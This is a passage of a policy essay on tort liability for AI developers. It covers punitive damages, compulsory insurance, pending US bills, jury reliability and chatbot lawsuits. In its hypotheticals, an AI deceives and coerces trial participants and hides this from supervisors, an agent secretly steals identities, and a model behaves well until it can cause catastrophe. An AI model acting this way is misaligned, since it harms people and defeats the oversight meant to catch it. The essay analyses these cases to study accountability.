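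| | What the family must prove about the developer | Main obstacle when a criminal misuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable precautions | Naming a precaution that a court would expect |
| Product liability | It supplied a defective product | Showing that a model is a product, and that a useful skill is a defect |
| Strict liability | It carried on an abnormally dangerous activity | Persuading a court to extend the rule to AI |

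Causation is hard to prove under all three doctrines. If the criminals could have done the same with a rival's model, the developer will argue that its own model made no difference. The best evidence is probably in the developer's logs. NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that victims may not recognise that an AI system led to their injury. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might never learn who made the virus, let alone which model they used.

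A company can contribute to harm too indirectly to be held liable for it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which Meta releases a model openly and Chinese companies learn from it and catch up. OpenAI rushes its next model in response, and that model hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable, although its release contributed to the harm.

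### How damages enter a release decision

A developer about to release a model might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will have to pay $1 billion in court-ordered damages for harm the model causes. Its expected damages, the chance multiplied by the amount, would be $1 million. If another month of testing would cost $400,000 and halve the chance, it would reduce expected damages by $500,000. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to run the tests even if no official had looked at the model.

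Few companies can estimate such chances precisely, but a lawyer who warns the board about a billion-dollar lawsuit has a similar effect. A company also knows its technology better than a regulator does, and it can choose the cheapest effective precaution, including one no regulator has thought of.

Liability also gives some power to people who have no other influence over the company. A farmer who has never used a chatbot can sue if a model injures her, and the developer has to take that possibility into account. Weil considers this one of liability's main advantages.

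But the company still makes the decision, so premise 3 is true only in the weak sense that a court can judge the decision afterwards. In republican terms, liability reduces the company's impunity more than its discretion. A rich company may knowingly expose people to a risk they would have refused if it expects to profit even after paying damages.

### Weil's proposal

Suppose the release in the example also has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million, ten times that from the smaller accident. But no company could pay $10 trillion, and after such a disaster there might be no functioning courts to order it to. Ordinary damages therefore make the company weigh only $1 million of the $11 million in total expected harm.

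Weil wants to close this gap with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish and deter especially bad conduct. Weil would also award them when a model causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for creating the catastrophic risk while the company still existed and had money.

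In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

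Let *p* be the chance of a smaller accident that courts can compensate, *q* the chance of the catastrophe and *C* the monetary value of the harm it would cause. Punitive damages of *qC* cover the catastrophic risk fully only if the smaller accident is certain to happen, because the company pays them only if that accident happens. The less likely the accident is, the larger the award has to be, so the punitive damages must equal *qC*/*p*.

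In the earlier example, *qC* is $10 million and *p* is 1 in 1,000, so the award must be $10 billion. With $1 billion in compensation added, the company would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of an $11 billion bill. It would therefore weigh an expected cost of $11 million, which is the full expected harm.

The difference affects which precautions a company will pay for. A $3 million safeguard that halves both risks prevents $5.5 million of expected harm. Under ordinary damages, it would reduce the company's expected damages by only $500,000, so the company wouldn't buy it. With the punitive damages, it would reduce them by the full $5.5 million.

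### When preventing accidents does not prevent catastrophes

The calculation works only if the same precautions reduce both harms. Suppose the company installs a cheap filter that halves the chance of the billion-dollar accident but does nothing about the catastrophe. The filter prevents $500,000 of expected harm but cuts the company's expected damages by $5.5 million. The remaining expected harm is $10.5 million, but the company expects to pay only $5.5 million, unless a later jury knows enough to double the punitive award.

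In an online discussion, Weil accepted that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the risk of the larger one. Juries would have to judge this from expert evidence. A better monitor for deceptive agents might count as such a precaution, but a filter that removes embarrassing answers would not.

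Some catastrophes may come without warning. A model might behave well until it had the opportunity to do enormous damage, or a terrorist's first successful attack might kill millions. Weil doesn't think this is especially likely, but he concedes that liability would do too little to deter such risks. Companies and insurers that expected no smaller accidents would also expect no punitive damages.

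### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

American courts would not award $10 billion in this case today. They usually require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could seldom prove after an AI accident. Legislatures or state courts could drop this requirement.

The Constitution limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages in a case with $1 million in compensation. It held that due process will rarely permit punitive damages far above nine times the compensation. When the compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount.

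The $10 billion award is ten times the compensation, so it might just fall within the looser limit but would clearly exceed the stricter one. If the award could only equal the compensation, the company would pay $2 billion after the accident and would weigh $2 million of the $11 million. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation.

Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios of punitive damages to compensation. In 1993, for example, the Supreme Court let stand a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that includes nearly everyone exposed to a catastrophe. Because these limits come from the Constitution, neither a state nor Congress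 can remove them with an ordinary law.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $100,000 treats a $10 million accident as if it cost $100,000, because that is the most she can lose. She therefore takes too little care, takes part in dangerous activities too often and has less reason to buy liability insurance.

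The threat of Weil's punitive damages also works best on the richest developers. A start-up worth $2 billion would go bankrupt if it faced the $11 billion bill, so it would weigh an expected loss of about $2 million instead of $11 million.

Weil's remedy is to require companies to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. An insurer would examine the model and base the premium on its risk, so the company would pay for that risk as soon as it deployed the model. A company could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money.

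This insurance requirement would give private insurers something close to a veto over new models, though a refused developer could try another insurer. Weil calls the arrangement a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. Insurers have better incentives than the auditors in Illinois, because they lose their own money if they approve a dangerous model. But they aren't obliged to give reasons for their decisions, and the people at risk have no say in them.

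Insurers can also go bankrupt. None could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so an insurer has the same reason as the start-up to ignore most of the loss. Punitive damages in smaller cases would correct this only if the policy covered them, and some states, including California and New York, prohibit such coverage.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much nuclear power companies have to pay after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit, leaving the public to bear the rest. Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can require it, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants AI developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

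### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan would instead base AI liability mainly on negligence, partly because negligence covers every stage of a model's development and use. A company can be careless in guarding a model against theft, using it internally or giving it to the wrong customer, even if the model has no defect or has not been sold.

Another reason is that strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes without rewarding it for the benefits to others. Suppose the release in the example would earn the developer $8 million and bring $20 million of benefits to other people, including hospitals that use the model to repair their software. Under Weil's full proposal, the developer would withhold the model because the $11 million in expected harm exceeds its $8 million in revenue. The public would lose a release whose total benefits of $28 million exceed its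 expected harm by $17 million. A court deciding what precautions were reasonable could consider the benefits to others.

Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. He also thinks companies can often reduce risks without making a model much less useful. Subsidies are a good answer in principle, but officials would have to decide which benefits deserve them, and liability was supposed to avoid such judgments.

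Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has gaps. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim, because her loss is purely economic. He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He also suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions, a jury should be able to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, so the victim needn't discover what the company did wrong.

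A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, goes further. For example, if a user told an agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole people's identities, the developer would be liable even if it had been careful, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the agent intended or could have foreseen the theft. The bill wouldn't help the hospital, because the criminals who attacked it intended the harm.

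The most serious problem Ramakrishnan raises applies to liability in general. If a company investigates a danger and records what it finds, a plaintiff can later use the record to prove that the company knew. Liability therefore discourages companies from looking for risks and telling others about them, even though the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about those risks. Strict liability may weaken this incentive, because the victim doesn't have to prove what the company knew. But Weil's punitive damages would restore it, since a company's own estimate of catastrophic risk would be the best evidence for a larger award.

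Ramakrishnan concludes that the government urgently needs to oversee how companies investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. He still wants tort law as a backstop because companies may capture a regulator or know much more than it does.

He had defended a similar division of labour in an earlier Lawfare article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung. In Weil's summary, they thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation was in place. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, and worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that some developers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

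Weil answers that a statute could announce the rules before the first case. He adds that regulators must also estimate catastrophic risk, and must do so earlier than a jury, which has already seen how a system failed. He also thinks liability is better suited than regulation to a subject on which experts disagree, because a victim can sue without anyone first agreeing on the size of the risk.

That last argument is convincing for ordinary compensation, since a jury can count the injured and add up their losses. It is less convincing for punitive damages, because the jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the same disagreement arises again. In the worked example, a jury that put the chance at 1 in 10 million would award $1 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 100,000 would award $100 billion. Since a developer can't predict which jury it will get, it can't use the award to choose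 its precautions very accurately.

### Small developers

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objects that state liability rules would hold back innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil responds that strict liability is at least simple, because a small company doesn't need to hire lawyers to follow fifty different sets of state compliance rules.

Legislators can also exempt small companies. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. The bill would not apply to start-ups, university researchers, ordinary software companies or users. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat frontier models as products and let victims recover damages from any responsible company in the supply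 chain.

Compulsory insurance would be harder on start-ups than on large companies. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium for the release in the example would be $11 million, which a large company could easily afford but a start-up might not. The start-up's model would be just as dangerous, however, and if the law excused the start-up from paying, people like the farmer would bear part of the cost of its business. A start-up with a harmless model would pay very little, so insurance is fairer to newcomers than an audit that costs every company the same.

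### Bills to expand liability

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make it easier to sue AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. That classification would settle the first question in the family's product claim, but to prove a faulty design, the family would still have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

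The CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on October 7, 2026, is closer to the hospital's situation. It would make suing AI developers easier for third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Six days earlier, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This standard is close to negligence, but the bill includes criminal penalties as well as civil ones. Murphy said that the heads of AI companies could face prison.

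States are considering their own liability rules. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users, but not for injuries to a patient who had never used the chatbot. When *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* appeared in the National Law Review, the bill had passed neither house and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

### Efforts to shield developers

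In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited lawsuits against AI developers over critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

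In the worked example, such a shield would leave almost nothing of the $1 million that the company weighs, unless the company had been reckless. It would remove the incentive for the most harmful accidents but keep it for smaller ones. SB 315, the Illinois audit law, contains no such shield.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's narrower RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers disclose how the systems work. The Independent reported that the professionals would remain liable. The protection wouldn't cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and the family of the dead patient could still sue over the hacking because it didn't involve a professional's use of the model.

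Companies can also shift liability by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms bind only the customers who accept them, so they can't stop anyone else from suing the provider. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable even against customers.

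None of the federal proposals described here had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes them first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats in the next Senate. A liability bill will therefore usually need at least four Republican votes. Hawley's support for two of these bills suggests that some Republicans are open to a liability law. A president who prefers lawsuits to regulation also has less reason to veto a liability law than a licensing one.

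## Courts and juries: a check that no single official controls

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to stop a model, while a private lawsuit doesn't depend on any one official. If criminals use a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, her family can sue the developer without a regulator's permission, and a minister who admires the developer can't stop the case. An article in Lawfare describes liability as enforced "in a decentralized manner by harmed private parties", unlike safety standards that a central authority writes and enforces.

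Juries make courts hard to capture. A company knows years ahead which agency officials to befriend, but it doesn't know who its jurors will be until the trial begins, and they serve only for that trial. They aren't hoping for a job at the company, and no legislature sets their budget. If one jury gets a case wrong, another can decide the next case differently.

But the check has limits. Most injured people can't pay a lawyer by the hour, so they need one who will work for a share of the award, and lawyers turn down cases that won't pay. A legislature can also bar a class of victims from suing. In 2005 Congress shielded gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their weapons, and it told courts to dismiss the cases already pending. The executive can ask courts to dismiss individual cases that it says would expose state secrets. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010),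 five men accused a private company of helping the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured, and a federal appeals court ended the case on those grounds. An AI developer that works for the military might benefit from the same rule.

### Why ordinary citizens decide

The original US Constitution guaranteed juries only in criminal trials, and its opponents feared that federal judges would have too much power over civil cases. The Seventh Amendment (1791) addressed this fear by preserving the right to a jury in federal civil cases worth more than $20 and restricting judges' power to re-examine facts that a jury has decided. The amendment doesn't bind state courts, which hear most tort cases, but nearly all state constitutions contain a similar right. The democratic argument for juries is that judges are officials too, so citizens should hold part of the power to judge. Alexis de Tocqueville,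 who studied American democracy in the 1830s, called the jury a political institution for this reason.

Jurors are not accountable in the way premise 4 describes. Nobody elects them or can vote them out, and they usually give no reasons for a verdict, whereas Pettit would require an official to give reasons. But premise 5 is easier to defend for a jury than for an agency that can forbid any model, because almost any adult citizen may have to serve and each jury decides only one case.

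The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend private lawsuits on other grounds. *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020) sets out their civil recourse theory, which holds that a person who has been wronged is entitled to hold the wrongdoer to account. It rejects the view that tort law is mainly a tool for preventing accidents. Because the state forbids the victim to take revenge, it owes her access to a court. She may sue, settle or drop the matter, and no official can decide for her that it isn't worth pursuing. But the theory does little for people who were merely exposed to danger. Their earlier article *Unrealized Torts* (2002) argues that increasing someone's risk of injury is not ordinarily a wrong for which she can sue.

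The law professor Alexandra Lahav's *In Praise of Litigation* (2017) describes lawsuits as a way for citizens to take part in government. A plaintiff can make a powerful opponent answer her questions under oath. She can also bring out information that other people can use and ask a court to declare what the law requires. Even if she loses, a legislature can act on what she uncovered.

### From complaint to appeal

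The family first files a complaint setting out what they think the developer did wrong. The developer can ask the judge to dismiss it. To decide, the judge assumes that the family's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The patient's family would face much the same argument.

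If the judge lets the case continue, discovery begins. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The family's lawyers could ask for the model's test results, the messages in which staff discussed its release, and the logs of the criminals' accounts. Under a disclosure law, the company writes its own account of its conduct, but in discovery its opponents choose the questions and read messages that employees wrote before anybody had sued. A judge can penalise a company that refuses to hand over documents or destroys them.

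The judge also limits discovery to material that is relevant and worth the cost of producing. Companies can often mark documents as confidential, so the family's lawyers may read some that the public can't see until someone uses them in open court.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission, shows the reach and limits of discovery. Associated Press' *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which lawyers presented emails, diary entries and text messages, and former board members testified about their concerns over Sam Altman. But the judge didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI, and the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Which evidence comes out depends on the legal dispute, and that dispute may have little to do with what the public most needs to know.

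Before trial, the judge can exclude experts whose methods are unreliable and can end the case if no reasonable jury could find for one side. Meta tried to end a case this way after a group of states accused it of addicting children. It argued that psychiatrists' diagnostic manual doesn't recognise social media addiction, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026) explains, but the case went to trial.

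At the trial, the judge explains the law, and the jury decides what happened and how much the developer should pay. In California, nine of 12 jurors can reach a verdict, but federal juries must normally be unanimous. Afterwards, the judge can order a new trial, make the family choose between a smaller award and a new trial, or set the verdict aside if the evidence couldn't support it. Appeal judges can correct legal errors and reduce punitive damages that exceed the constitutional limit. A jury therefore has much less power than headlines about its verdict suggest, and fewer than one in 100 federal civil cases now ends in a trial.

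### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia filed one of the first major test cases in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims, including product liability, to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

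In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases, on terms that were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). No jury heard the case, and the public never saw the evidence that a trial would have brought out. By then, Character.AI had already stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In October 2026 the company went bankrupt after several lawsuits and serious trouble earning revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so anyone who sues it now may collect little.

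Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and ask for a jury. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to hide his plans from his family. According to Orlins, in *Objection*, they also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm during the conversations. The Raines filed their complaint before discovery, and no jury has tested these allegations.

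OpenAI answered that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and that he had broken its terms of service. It also argued that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, but the logs it submitted are sealed, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. News reports up to early December 2026 mention neither a verdict nor a settlement.

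OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since the Raines sued. It published plans to improve its safeguards the day they sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 and introduced parental controls. In May 2026 it added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions, but parts of it work only for adults who have agreed beforehand (Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*). Thubron attributes several of the early changes to the lawsuit. Press coverage and political pressure grew at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit achieved on its own.

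Another case is closer to the hospital patient's, because the victim wasn't the person using the chatbot. In 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California court, which combined the case with a dozen others. In April 2026, a federal judge let a separate lawsuit by Soelberg's own estate continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

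### The social media verdicts

Juries have gone further with social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing their platforms to hook young users. It awarded a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube is challenging it too (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

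The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. In August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The case tests what juries will do, but not the private right to sue, because the state's attorney general brought it and could have dropped it.

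| Case | Result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | No trial | Settled on undisclosed terms |
| Raine v. OpenAI | No verdict reported | No settlement reported |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | $6 million | Both companies contesting the verdict |
| New Mexico v. Meta, on child safety | $942 million in total | Meta had said it would appeal the jury's verdict |
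| Second Los Angeles trial, two teenagers | No verdict | Settled by all four companies |

These lawsuits revealed company documents that the public would probably not have seen otherwise. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. According to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US*, other documents from the trials show that companies knew about the risk of addiction. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to be addictive.

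In August 2026, during the states' trial, Meta settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The jury's $6 million award in K.G.M.'s case may have contributed to the settlement. That sum is trivial to Meta, but the four companies face more than 3,000 similar lawsuits by individuals. If every plaintiff won $6 million, the total would be more than $18 billion. Most would probably win less or nothing, but a first verdict gives both sides some idea of what the remaining cases are worth. The jury's influence is uncertain, though, because Meta also faced the states' own demand for up to $1.4 trillion.

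All these cases concern injuries to particular people. K.G.M. could name the apps she used and describe what happened to her. Survivors of an engineered pandemic would find causation much harder to prove. The verdicts are good evidence that ordinary citizens can hold a large technology company to account for its design decisions, but much weaker evidence that they could do so after a catastrophe.

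### How erratic juries are

Critics of juries often cite an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein published in 1998. They gave 899 people eligible for jury service in Texas short descriptions of injuries for which a company was to blame. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely it should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers then randomly grouped the answers into simulated juries of 12.

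Two simulated juries usually agreed on which companies deserved more punishment, with a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. For dollar awards, the correlation was only about 0.4. The participants shared a sense of what was wrong but had no common scale for turning it into money. In a follow-up with about 500 mock juries, the same researchers found that letting jurors talk to each other, as real jurors do, tended to raise awards without making them more predictable.

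These results support the objection that developers couldn't predict the awards Weil proposes. The Supreme Court declined to rely on this research in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) because Exxon had partly funded it. The researchers suggested a remedy in which jurors would still rate how much punishment a company deserves, but judges or legislators would convert the ratings into dollars.

Even if juries are erratic, they may be no worse than judges. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2002) compared punitive damages awarded by juries and judges in real trials from 1996 in 45 large American counties. They found no substantial evidence that juries awarded punitive damages more often, and both juries and judges set them in similar proportion to compensation. Juries' awards varied more, but very few fell outside the range that judges might have chosen.

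The comparison is imperfect because judges and juries hear different kinds of cases. Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi (2004) analysed the same survey and concluded that juries awarded punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than judges did. They also identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95 per cent of them. Juries therefore seem fairly reliable in ordinary cases and least predictable in the very large ones that a frontier developer would fear most.

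### One jury and the whole country

A judge or a few jurors in one state can affect people elsewhere who had no part in choosing them. In October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The penalty comes to roughly $12,000 for each of New Mexico's approximately 2.1 million inhabitants. The Raines want a court to order age verification, parental consent and quarterly audits of ChatGPT. If OpenAI lost and found it too expensive to run a separate version for California, a judge there would change the product for everyone.

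The Constitution bars a state from using punitive damages to change conduct that is lawful elsewhere. A single verdict also doesn't bind juries in other states, so a company can refuse to change its product and keep fighting. These limits make one jury less powerful than one national regulator. Still, a company that faces thousands of lawsuits will focus most on the strictest juries, much as it does on the strictest state legislature.

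Courts are also open to people whom American voters and officials have little reason to consider. In October 2026 the parents of a 15-year-old boy who died in Lebanon sued OpenAI in San Francisco, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). A resident of Lagos, who can't vote out an American regulator, could also try suing there. She might not get a trial, because American judges can dismiss a case if they think a court in another country is more suitable.

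### Secret settlements and arbitration

Every plaintiff controls her own case, so the company can pay her to end it. The individual cases in Los Angeles after K.G.M.'s have followed this pattern. In June 2026, YouTube reached a confidential settlement with a 15-year-old (CNA, *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial*, 2026). At the next trial, Meta settled after jury selection began, and Snap settled on November 2, before its chief executive could testify (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*).

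A family may reasonably accept a confidential settlement to get money sooner and avoid years of appeals and questions about a child's private life. But other people then lose the evidence and the ruling that Lahav values. Civil recourse theory gives no grounds for objecting, since the claim is the family's to give up. Legislatures can limit the secrecy without forbidding settlements. A 1990 Florida law, for example, voids agreements that conceal a public hazard.

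Arbitration can keep a case from reaching a jury. Many companies put a clause in their terms of service that sends disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision is hard to appeal and whose hearings are usually closed. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause even though it prevented customers from suing as a group. A federal judge in California, however, refused to let Microsoft force an antitrust case by ChatGPT users into arbitration, but dismissed the antitrust claim itself (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

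Like other contract terms, these clauses ordinarily don't bind outsiders such as the patient's family. Most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders too, so arbitration is a smaller obstacle for them than for a company's own customers.

Lawsuits are also less decentralized than the number of courts suggests, because the same lawyers can bring many of them. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all five of the Character.AI cases settled in January and now represents the Lebanese family. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints shared long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A flawed legal theory in one of these lawsuits is likely to appear in the others.

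### Dean Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, set out a broader case against AI liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. His main example is Dewayne Johnson, a groundskeeper who developed cancer after a hose broke and soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which later rulings cut to about $21 million, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered Roundup an unlikely cause of cancer. Ball asks why jurors should overrule expert regulators. He compares the system to a casino, in which a few plaintiffs win fortunes while most injured people get nothing. He also objects that judges and scholars created modern product liability largely without a vote by any legislature. He argues that liability costs drove vaccine makers out of the market and made insurance hard for day-care centres to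 afford.

Roundup is a less convincing example than Ball suggests. He lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that cleared it, but the WHO's cancer agency classified its active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's conclusion about its cancer risk because the evidence didn't adequately support it. Documents from the lawsuits suggested that employees of Monsanto, Roundup's maker, had secretly helped write an influential review that declared it safe, and the journal retracted that review in 2025. These events show that regulators can rely on flawed evidence and that a lawsuit can expose the flaws, though they don't prove that Roundup caused Johnson's cancer.

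*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) answers Ball's wider argument by arguing that judges and juries have long balanced safety against the needs of new industries, and that no evidence suggests they can't do so for AI. Even when courts act first without a vote, legislatures can later vote to correct them, as Congress did in 1986 when it set up a separate compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

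Ball would like contracts to settle more of these disputes. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he also considers protecting developers that follow industry standards. A Hyperdimensional reader replied in the comments that a bystander has no contract with the developer, and that if she can't sue a careless company, she bears a loss the company could have prevented far more easily. The reader added that juries can already treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care, and that making it conclusive would let companies with a financial interest decide how careful they have to be. Ball answered that such injuries to outsiders are probably rare, and that "random judges and juries" shouldn't decide highly technical questions.

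Ball took a much more favourable view of the Raines' lawsuit. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, he called it "the tort system working as designed". Legislators in Europe, California and Colorado had written long AI laws and bills, but none mentioned sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. The Raines drew attention to it because they had seen what it could do. Ball still worries about frivolous claims, and he wants both legislation to guide judges and better technical standards for chatbots that talk to people in distress.

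### Harm that must come first

Ball's praise for the Raine lawsuit depends on society learning from harm that has already happened. That is terrible but tolerable when the lessons from one death can prevent the next, but not when the first case is a pandemic. Ball himself thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to guard against such extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

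A court can sometimes order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous before it injures anyone. But in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people can't win damages in federal court merely because they face a risk of future harm. To get such an order, they must show that the harm is imminent and substantial. A farmer who fears that a model will help somebody start a pandemic almost certainly couldn't show this.

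An attorney general has more freedom to sue. California's Rob Bonta could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack even though it killed nobody. TV3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* quotes him as calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. But Bonta is an elected official who chose to bring this case and can choose to settle it. People who want a court to prevent a catastrophe, rather than compensate them for one, will usually need an official to act for them.

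## State–industry fusion: when the overseer and the companies become partners

A government that regulates an AI company may also buy its models, own its shares or need its help in a war. Some critics of regulation worry that this will lead to state–industry fusion, in which government and AI companies act as one power and neither checks the other. Fusion would make premise 5 false, because the state's power would add to the companies' power instead of limiting it.

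### How fusion differs from capture and command

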